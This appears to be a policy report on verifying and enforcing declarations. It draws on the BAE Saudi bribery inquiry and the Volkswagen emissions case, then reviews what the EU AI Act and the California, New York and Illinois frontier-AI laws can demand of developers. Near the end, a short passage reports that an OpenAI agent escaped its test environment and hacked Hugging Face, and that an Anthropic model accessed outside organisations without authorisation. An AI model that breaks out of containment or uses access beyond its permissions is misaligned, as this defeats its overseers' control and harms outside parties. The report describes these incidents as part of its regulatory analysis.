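In the mid-1980s Britain and Saudi Arabia agreed on a series of arms deals known as Al Yamamah, under which BAE supplied and supported military aircraft. Allegations of bribery reached the British authorities by 2001, but nobody opened a full investigation until July 2004. The OECD examiners saw correspondence suggesting that officials had taken the British economy into account during that delay, which Article 5 forbids.

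The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes large frauds in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, took on the case and in October 2005 served a notice requiring BAE to disclose its payments to agents. British officials use a very similar power to collect chemical declarations. BAE asked the Attorney General, the minister who oversees the SFO, to halt the inquiry. Its main reason, according to the High Court's *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), was that the inquiry would almost inevitably stop Britain "securing its largest export contract in the last decade", a sale of Typhoon fighter aircraft.

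The Attorney General's office asked other ministers for their views and reminded them of Article 5. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, replied in December 2005 and described the trade and security interests at stake. He suggested that Article 5 might not bar prosecutors from considering those interests when taking "an early view" of whether an investigation was viable. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, let the inquiry continue.

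In July 2006 the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives then told Prime Minister Tony Blair's chief of staff that unless the inquiry stopped, there would be no Typhoon contract, and close cooperation on intelligence and diplomacy would end. The High Court accepted this account because the government did not dispute it. Prince Bandar, the Saudi official whom the claimants accused of making the threat, had no opportunity to respond.

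Wardle met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times in November and December. The ambassador told him that "British lives on British streets" were at risk. On 8 December Blair wrote to Goldsmith. He acknowledged Article 5 and based his argument on national security, but added that he was also concerned about the damage to the Typhoon negotiations. Wardle closed the inquiry on 14 December, and the SFO announced that it had given no weight to commercial interests.

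Goldsmith also thought the evidence was weak. BAE maintained that the Saudi government had approved its payments, and under the old British laws a payment approved by the official's employer might not count as a bribe. The SFO thought it could overcome this defence and would not accept weak evidence as a reason for stopping. The OECD examiners said that allowing such a defence would breach the Convention. An outdated law had therefore given the government another reason to drop the case.

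### Whether national security justified the decision

The government had a serious argument, because bombers had killed 52 people in London in July 2005 and officials considered Saudi intelligence essential to preventing more attacks. Helen Garlick, a senior SFO official who had earlier doubted the warnings, asked how, if the investigation "caused another 7/7", the SFO could defend pursuing a case that might not even succeed.

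Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision in court. In April 2008 the High Court ruled against the SFO. The judges called the decision a "surrender" to a threat and found no evidence that anyone in government had seriously considered another way to respond.

In July 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned that ruling (Bingham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2008, *Opinions of the Lords of Appeal*). All five judges held that Wardle had stayed within his legal discretion when he put British lives ahead of the investigation, which was the only question they considered. Four of them doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise. Baroness Hale disagreed on that point and found it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official should feel obliged to give way to a threat. According to the legal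 blog Head of Legal, the ruling came close to endorsing the decision itself.

The Lords did not decide whether Wardle had complied with Article 5. Parliament had never made the article part of British law, so it did not limit his discretion, and the Lords left its meaning to the working group. Wardle had also told the court that he would have stopped the inquiry even if he had thought Article 5 forbade doing so. This was an unusual example of the dualist gap, because Britain had passed criminal laws that reached its companies but had not given the treaty's instructions to prosecutors legal force at home. Corner House's summary of the ruling concludes that Britain was in breach of its international obligations whether or not Wardle had acted lawfully. The summary is right about the missing domestic rule, but the lack of a rule does not settle whether the decision itself broke Article 5.

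The working group's examiners, from Canada and France, assumed for the sake of analysis that Article 5 might allow an exception for national security, but did not rule on the question. They concluded that when forbidden and permitted reasons both favour dropping a case, a prosecutor should examine the permitted reason strictly, and more strictly the stronger the forbidden reason is.

The OECD examiners found that the British decision fell short of that test. The SFO's only direct source on the danger was the ambassador, who appeared to have helped negotiate the Typhoon deal. The SFO never consulted the security services itself. Their published views were that the threats were real and that the Saudis "might" withdraw cooperation, which leaves open how likely this was. After the SFO's meetings with the ambassador, the government does not seem to have told the Saudis that prosecutors were independent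 or asked allies to help resist the threat. The four Law Lords had pointed out that a prosecutor has no diplomatic access to the Saudi government. The examiners replied that the British government did have that access, and that Article 5 also covers the government's conduct.

This criticism is persuasive, but it does not show that Blair or Wardle was insincere. Security may well have been the real reason for stopping the investigation. However, trade also favoured stopping it, and ministers had raised the export contract about seven months before the threat, so other parties to the Convention could not reliably tell which reason was decisive.

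### How other governments reviewed the case

The working group expressed "serious concerns" in January 2007 and again in March, when it ordered a special review of Britain. The British government left many of the examiners' 125 questions unanswered, including some about the Saudi case.

In March 2007 the government told the group that whatever ministers had thought or said about the commercial side was "of no consequence", because Wardle alone had made the decision. The group had not seen the ministers' 2005 letters, which became public in February 2008 only because the two campaign groups had sued. Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007) reports that the government had by then publicly admitted withholding key information from the group. Other parties to the Convention had asked Britain for evidence for their own inquiries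 into Al Yamamah, but had not received it by October 2008.

That month's OECD report described the group as "disappointed and seriously concerned". The group recommended a new bribery law, effective penalties for companies and a binding rule that prosecutors follow Article 5. It also asked Britain to consider reopening the Saudi inquiry if the circumstances changed, and to stop requiring the Attorney General's consent for each bribery prosecution. In most of the country, prosecutions for false chemical declarations still need a minister's consent.

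The group could not fine Britain or overrule it. Its main sanction was to ask for written reports on the new law at each of its meetings, and to warn that business partners and development banks might have to examine British companies more closely. This harms a country with large exporters, though far less than losing the Typhoon contract would.

By 2008 Britain was otherwise enforcing its bribery laws more actively. It had 24 open investigations in August, and around the same time it won its first conviction for foreign bribery. The managing director of a security company received a suspended sentence for paying £83,000 to two Ugandan officials. The case numbers had clearly improved, but they could not show whether prosecutors would treat a company as important as BAE in the same way.

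Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010, more than ten years after the working group first asked for a new law. The Act creates a specific offence of bribing a foreign official. A company is also guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The Act also moved the power to consent to prosecutions from the Attorney General to the heads of the prosecuting agencies. The working group probably deserves only part of the credit for these changes. It had pressed for most of them, but the government's own law reform advisers had been doing the same since 1998. The Act does not make Article 5 part of British law.

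### The American guilty plea

In December 2006, Garlick warned that if Britain dropped the case, the United States might well take it up. Six months later, BAE announced that the US Justice Department was investigating the company, according to BAE Systems (2010).

In March 2010 BAE Systems pleaded guilty in Washington to conspiring to defraud the United States, make false statements and break arms export rules, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty and Ordered to Pay $400 Million*. It paid a fine of $400 million. BAE did not plead guilty to bribery. From 2000 to 2002 it had promised American agencies that it would set up procedures to prevent bribery, and it knowingly failed to do so. It had also concealed commissions that it should have declared when American technology needed an export licence. The Justice Department put BAE's gain from these false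 statements and omissions at more than $200 million.

The plea covered some of the conduct the SFO had been investigating. BAE admitted that it had not properly checked benefits to a Saudi official with influence over fighter sales. It had also agreed to transfer more than £10 million and $9 million to a Swiss account, knowing that some of the money would probably go to the same official. Because the charge was lying, American prosecutors did not have to prove that the payments were bribes or that the Saudi government had not approved them. A false-statement offence could be useful against an AI company for the same reason, since prosecutors might find it easier to show that the company lied about a training run than to establish exactly how large the run was.

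The British settlement announced at the same time was much narrower. BAE pleaded guilty to failing to keep adequate accounting records for the sale of a radar system to Tanzania. A court fined it £500,000 in December 2010, and the company paid the rest of an agreed £30 million for the benefit of the Tanzanian people. No British court has tried the Saudi allegations.

The United States could act against BAE partly because it had less to lose. The Saudi threat was aimed at Britain, and American arms manufacturers compete with BAE. BAE also did business with American agencies and had made statements to them that prosecutors could check. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked the SFO for its "significant assistance", which suggests that the British investigators' work was useful even though their own government had stopped them.

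### Approval in one state, sales in all

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, the approval authority of one member state must certify that the model meets the rules. The carmaker chooses the authority, and every other member state must accept the certificate. This spares the carmaker from repeating tests in every country, but the other states rely on the first one's work, much as the parties to an arms treaty rely on a home state's declarations.

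Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), an agency of the transport ministry, was the authority for many Volkswagen models. A technical service, which is a testing company that the manufacturer pays, usually ran the tests. For the emissions test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds.

European Regulation 715/2007 already banned defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. It allowed exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. It also required member states to set penalties for using the devices and for making false declarations during approval. But until 2016 manufacturers did not have to give the authority a full account of how their software managed emissions, so an official could follow the approval procedure correctly and never learn what the software did on the road.

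### How outsiders found Volkswagen's software

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hoped to show that diesel cars could be clean in everyday use, so it commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to drive three of them on American roads with measuring equipment on board. In May 2014 the researchers reported that two Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests exceeded the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs, on the road. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit.

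The California Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and recalled its American cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's engineers tested the updated cars and still found high emissions, so the regulators refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested and fully turned on the emission controls only during tests. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September, and Volkswagen soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

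German officials had reason to investigate sooner. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre published road tests in which diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limits allowed. In 2017 a European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded that member states had failed in their legal duty to enforce the ban on defeat devices, and that none had found Volkswagen's.

In the KBA's defence, the law required only the laboratory test, and most manufacturers' diesels polluted more on the road than in the test, so Volkswagen's did not stand out. American regulators had also certified the cars for years without noticing the violation. The two regulators diverged in 2014, when outsiders produced evidence and the American officials kept questioning Volkswagen until it ran out of explanations.

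### Germany's response

The German authorities did act once the software became public knowledge. In October 2015 the KBA rejected Volkswagen's proposal for a voluntary recall and ordered the company to recall 2.4 million cars in Germany. The transport ministry then had the KBA test 53 models from a range of manufacturers. In April 2016 the ministry announced that manufacturers would voluntarily recall another 630,000 cars.

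In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion. Only €5 million of that was a penalty, for failing to supervise its staff, and the other €995 million took back profits. German law does not allow the criminal conviction of a company. In the United States, Volkswagen had pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The German fine covered 10.7 million cars worldwide and the American penalty about 590,000, so per car they came to

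€1 billion ÷ 10.7 million ≈ €93 in Germany, and

$2.8 billion ÷ 590,000 ≈ $4,700 in the United States.

The comparison exaggerates the contrast because it leaves out what Volkswagen paid its customers and what the courts did later. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the company had deliberately deceived buyers and that they could return their cars for a partial refund. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

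The German state of Lower Saxony had reasons both to protect Volkswagen and to fine it. The state holds a fifth of the company's voting rights and two seats on its supervisory board, but it also employs the prosecutors in Braunschweig and received the fine. Germany's handling of the case after 2015 is evidence that a government will not always shield a company it depends on, although by then the American investigation had made leniency embarrassing.

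In December 2016 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against seven member states. It accused Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Britain, which had approved the Volkswagen group's cars, of failing to apply their penalties for defeat devices. It accused the Czech Republic, Greece and Lithuania of having no such penalties in their law. It also complained that Germany and Britain had refused to hand over all the technical information from their investigations.

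Governments were quicker to find fault with other countries' companies. In 2016 German officials tested Fiat cars and concluded that they contained an illegal defeat device, but Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the finding. Under the rules at the time, Germany could ask Italy to check the cars, but only Italy could withdraw the approval. The European Commission opened proceedings against Italy in 2017.

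### Letting others test the cars

In 2018 the EU replaced these rules with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. One state's approval is still valid across the EU, but every member state must now test cars already on its market, including those another state approved. Each must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the year before. The Commission can run its own tests and order EU-wide recalls. It can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, unless a member state has already punished the same violation.

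At that maximum, 10,000 non-compliant cars could cost a company €300 million. The Commission's power to fine matters most when the home state has done nothing, because a state can prevent a Commission fine by punishing its manufacturer itself. An AI treaty could likewise let the home state penalise its company first, and let an international body act if it did not. States would probably resist giving a treaty body this power, because they would lack the common court and common laws that the EU's members had already accepted when they agreed to it.

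The testing that exposed Volkswagen would be harder to copy for AI. The researchers in West Virginia needed only cars, measuring equipment and public roads. A training run leaves no such evidence in public, so a foreign government would need the data centre's records, held in the home state. Outsiders could still test what a model does, which would help if a treaty limited dangerous capabilities as well as the size of training runs.

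### An inquiry that stopped and one that never began

The two failures call for different remedies. Germany lacked information about Volkswagen, which road tests or access to the software would have supplied. More information would not have changed the outcome in Britain, where investigators were about to get the bank records when the BAE inquiry ended. A binding rule on which reasons prosecutors could consider, and a duty to write those reasons down, might have helped there.

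British law did not require anyone to record or publish the reasons for ending the inquiry. The OECD examiners thought the public learned of the decision only because the investigation was already known and the news could affect BAE's share price. If a National Authority stopped asking an AI company about a suspicious declaration, the public might not learn of it, particularly if the company was not publicly traded. A treaty could require each state to report how many such inquiries it had opened and closed, and why it closed each one, even if the state withheld the companies' names.

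American officials had influence over both companies because BAE needed export licences and Volkswagen needed certificates for its 2016 models. A government could similarly require a foreign AI company to answer questions before selling its services in its market. That would work only for companies that want to sell there, and a model built for the home state's military would never come up for approval.

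In both cases the United States was also investigating a foreign company, and it is easier to be strict with a foreign company than a domestic one. Its treatment of BAE and Volkswagen is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an American AI developer that filed a false declaration.

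## What the EU can demand from AI companies

Like the American action against BAE and Volkswagen, the EU's AI Act relies on access to a market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can require answers from a company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning a model that can do a wide range of tasks. This applies wherever the company is based and doesn't involve its own government.

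The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in every member state without national laws to implement it. It does not verify a treaty or limit the size of training runs, but it covers four of the five parts of a working law. The fifth part, an office that passes information to other governments, exists only for governments within the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can request documents on behalf of member states' regulators, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but it must keep trade secrets confidential.

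Companies have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### Notifying the Commission of a training run

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold.

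Suppose that the company in the example is based outside the EU and plans to sell its model there. Its 50,000 chips together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run reaches the threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 500,000 seconds,

or just under six days. The notification is therefore due by day 20 at the latest. It is probably due much earlier, because a company that books 50,000 chips for 100 days knows from the start that it will pass 10²⁵. The Commission would then hear about the run while it was still going on.

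The company would gain from understating its figure only if it reported less than 10²⁵, the threshold for the Act's extra duties on systemic-risk models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties as testing the model for weaknesses, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from cyberattack. Reporting 5 × 10²⁵ instead of 1.7 × 10²⁶ would not help, since both figures are over the threshold and the Act has no upper limit. But a company that claimed 8 × 10²⁴ would have to explain how it had used the other 95% of its chips' capacity.

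A developer that passes the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. If a developer stays silent, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of 60 independent scientists. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models. These powers work best for models the public can use, because outsiders can see how capable those models are.

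The Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market, and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. A company that trained a model only for its own use, or for its home state's military, could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission. The notification can also be due months before there is a product, so a company might delay it by claiming that it had not yet decided whether to sell in Europe.

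### The documentation and the public summary

Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give it to the AI Office on request. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the computing power used and the type and origin of the data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk.

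The invented treaty asks for three facts about the run. The AI Act would produce them unevenly.

| Fact | Where the company states it | Who receives it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Notification and technical documentation | AI Office | AI Office, by asking how many chips ran and for how long |
| Sources of data | Technical documentation, and in outline in a public summary | AI Office; the public sees only the summary | AI Office, and to some extent copyright holders and researchers |
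| Location of the data centre | No specific duty | Nobody, unless the AI Office asks | AI Office, if it needs to know in order to assess compliance |

The developer writes the public summary of its training data on a form that the AI Office designed. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others use their legal rights, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The developer reports the amount of text, images and other types of data by choosing among three very broad ranges, and does not have to reveal the mix of sources. It names large public datasets but says little about data it has licensed. It must name a private dataset obtained from someone else only if its use of that dataset is already public knowledge. For data taken from websites, it names its crawlers (the programs that collect pages),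 gives the dates of collection and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken.

Suppose the company took text from 2 million domains and obtained a private archive of medical records from a data broker. Its summary would name 200,000 of the domains and could describe the archive in a general phrase. A small company would list no more than 1,000 domains. The owner of an unlisted website could ask whether the company had used its pages, but the Commission only recommends that companies answer.

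Reporting the amount of training data in three very broad ranges is a reasonable compromise between the interests of copyright holders and the protection of trade secrets, but it would make a poor declaration under a treaty. The computation a training run needs depends partly on how much data the model learns from, so an exact figure for the data, unlike these ranges, would help outsiders judge whether the declared FLOP were plausible.

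Many developers have not published even this much. An exhaustive search in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. Many major developers had released updated models in that time without publishing a summary. Some of the missing summaries were not yet due, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. Even so, the low number suggests that companies gave the duty little priority while the Commission could not yet fine them.

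### Whether the Commission can see the training data

None of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models expressly covers training data. Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. A dataset is arguably information, so the Commission could perhaps ask for a sample or a full list of sources. Requesting the whole dataset would be harder to justify, because the Commission's notice on the training-data summary says the AI Office will not check whether a developer used specific content.

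If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission may demand, including the source code, the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The list does not include training data.

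The Commission could argue that the list is open-ended and that some employees can see the data. The developer could reply that Article 92 grants access to a model, not to the data used to make it. The developer's reading seems closer to the text, but if a developer refused access, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, would have to settle the question.

There is a similar gap for computing power. A model may be hosted in a different data centre from the one where it was trained, so officials who wanted to check the figure of 1.7 × 10²⁶ would probably have to request chip records under Article 91 and judge whether they were genuine. Neither article gives them an explicit right to enter a building and count chips, as inspectors might under a treaty.

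In one respect, though, the Commission has more freedom than the OPCW's inspectors, whom host-country officials watch as they work. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record how the Commission uses the model. This keeps the developer from learning which tests the evaluators ran and preparing for them next time.

### The penalty for a false answer

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaches the Act's duties, fails to answer a request or give access to a model, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3% of its turnover.

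The EU can fine a company for a wrong answer given through negligence, whereas negligence is not enough under Britain's law on chemical declarations. Blaming the engineers' arithmetic might therefore only reduce the fine. However, Article 101 penalizes the company and not the person who signed the answer. A developer that expected to earn billions from a model might treat the risk of a fine as a cost of doing business.

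The threat of losing access to the EU market is probably stronger. The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases, it can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect information, so a false answer gives a company no lasting protection. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus the length of any court case.

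Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said there were two sets of requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

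The Commission sent the first set to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented humans or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they responded to outside safety advice and how they monitored the use of released models. It sent the second set to more than 30 companies and asked how they complied with copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, the Commission chose companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. None of the reported questions were about the size of a training run.

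It is not entirely clear how binding these letters were. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls such requests legally binding, and under Article 91 the developer "shall supply the information requested". But Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, companies may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a false reply, as Mondaq explains. Euractiv describes something similar for the August letters, where a company could be fined for silence only after a second request. If that is the practice, a company with something to hide would do better to ignore the first letter than to lie in reply. It would gain some time, but officials would also learn from its silence where to look.

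The Commission was reviewing the replies in October. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had replied and that the Commission had not named them. A request does not establish a violation, and press reports through mid-October mention no fines.

During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies information requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, probably in part because the models misbehaved during testing and the Act excludes some pre-release work. Virkkunen maintains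 that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A treaty on training runs would face the same argument, so it should state plainly that its duties begin before a model is on sale.

### Questioning foreign companies without their governments

The AI Act removes the international link, where a government can falsify a company's figure. In the example, the home state could not change the figure to 5 × 10²⁵ to protect its national champion, because the company would report directly to Brussels. The state could still press the company to give the false figure itself, but the company would then risk a fine and the loss of its European sales.

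The Commission could therefore use its files to check a treaty declaration, much as an exporter's figures can be checked against an importer's. If the home state declared 5 × 10²⁵ and the company had told the AI Office 1.7 × 10²⁶, at least one figure would be wrong. The parties would first need an agreement that let the Commission use confidential documents this way. Companies might object that they had supplied the information for a different purpose, and some might answer the Commission less fully if they expected other governments to see the result.

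This arrangement depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe and its home government allowing it to comply. That government could, on security grounds, forbid its companies to hand over model weights or source code, and the developer would have to choose which law to break. The Commission could bar the model from the EU, but it would still not know how the developer had trained it.

The Commission is also trying to rely less on what companies tell it. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and that it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Such tests cannot show how many chips trained a model.

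### Whether a European developer would face the same pressure

For a developer such as the French company Mistral, the Commission is closer to a home regulator, and it has reasons to be lenient. Europe has few companies that could compete with the American and Chinese leaders. Virkkunen's portfolio covers "Technological Sovereignty" as well as enforcement of the Act, so the official who would question Mistral is also supposed to reduce Europe's dependence on Mistral's foreign rivals. The AI Office must also consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model. The board has no veto, but the consultation gives a developer's own government a chance to object.

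There is too little evidence from the AI Act to show whether any of this matters. Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request in August. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That may be a sensible use of staff time, since a company that answers informal questions fully may not need a formal letter. But the Commission could also spare a company it favours, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied because the Commission has not published the list of companies that received requests.

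Other EU digital laws offer some evidence of whether the Commission treats European and foreign companies alike. In January 2024 it sent information requests to 17 companies under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. They included the German fashion retailer Zalando as well as American and Chinese firms, according to Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). So the Commission does question European companies when they meet the same criteria. A fine would be a better test, because a request for information burdens a company little. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, according to etailment. That shows it will impose a large penalty on an American company, but not whether it would do the same to a European one.

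The Commission has also brought proceedings against Germany and Italy for protecting their carmakers. It answers to 27 member states, most of which have no leading AI developer to protect, so one company should have less influence over it than Volkswagen had in Germany or BAE in Britain.

The rules also make it harder to drop a case quietly. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how a business that builds products on a developer's model can complain to the Commission. If the Commission opens proceedings in response, it must hear the complainant before closing them. It must also close any proceedings with a formal decision. Britain had no comparable rule when it ended the BAE inquiry. But these protections apply only after the Commission opens proceedings, and it can send a request, accept a weak answer and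 stop there without opening any.

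## What the United States and China can demand from their own AI companies

The European Commission can question a foreign AI company that wants to sell in Europe. If a developer keeps its model at home, other governments have to rely on the home state, which for the most capable models is usually the United States or China. Neither country has a law that makes companies declare a training run's computing power, location and data sources, the three facts the invented treaty requires, but both can already demand some related information.

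### California's SB 53

In the United States, individual states have acted before Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers any frontier developer, meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

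The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ for later training would therefore be covered, because its total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. The invented treaty would need the same rule, or a company could stay under the treaty's limit by calling the later training a separate run.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million:

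- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days.
- When they release a model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers publish a much simpler report.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.
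- Like smaller frontier developers, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The duty to report on internal use goes further than the EU's rules in one respect, because it covers models that a company has not put on sale. But companies do not have to state in any of these reports how many operations a training run took or where it happened. The company in the example, with its run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, could comply fully without recording that number.

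The amount of computation used in training still decides whether the law applies. A company that claimed 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have no obligations under SB 53, and the law gives California officials no power to request chip records that might show otherwise. Legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, considering, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

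SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company could still be liable for a careless error. Britain's chemical weapons law, by contrast, punishes only those who lie knowingly. But a false figure for computing power might fall outside California's ban, unless the Attorney General could show that it was also a misleading statement about risk.

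The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with no prison term, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that lies breaks the law but does not face this fine. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while the bill was under discussion, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

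The maximum fine of $1 million is small next to the cost of the run in the example. The company used 50,000 chips for 2,400 hours, or 120 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $240 million, and the fine would add about 0.4%.

Employees might be a better source of evidence than the reports. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who knows how long the chips ran would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures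 to foreign governments or international inspectors, and its hotline does not reach them.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities. A company that trained a model for the military might therefore have very few obligations under the law. This would resemble a national security exclusion, except that a contract could create it without public notice.

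### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026 to match California's law more closely. The state can enforce it from January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the rewrite adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. Developers now face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

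Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* shows that New York's penalty covers false statements as well as missing reports. The original Act punished only developers who lied "knowingly", according to the National Law Review. The current ban covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This change made violations easier to prove, but New York also made the punishment much lighter.

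New York's main innovation is an office inside its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the office will enforce the Act, issue regulations and publish an annual report. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure with the office if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York. The office can impose civil penalties for false information in the disclosure, and $1,000 a day for failing to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

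This is the closest thing in the United States to a National Authority for AI, because it has its own budget and a register of companies to question, but it has no power to inspect them. The amended Act, which the New York State Senate publishes, has sections on transparency, reporting, violations and rulemaking, but none on inspections.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law built on the same template, so it presumably treats false statements much as the other two do. According to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, and must regularly send the agency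 summaries of the risks from internal use. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same maximum penalties as New York's.

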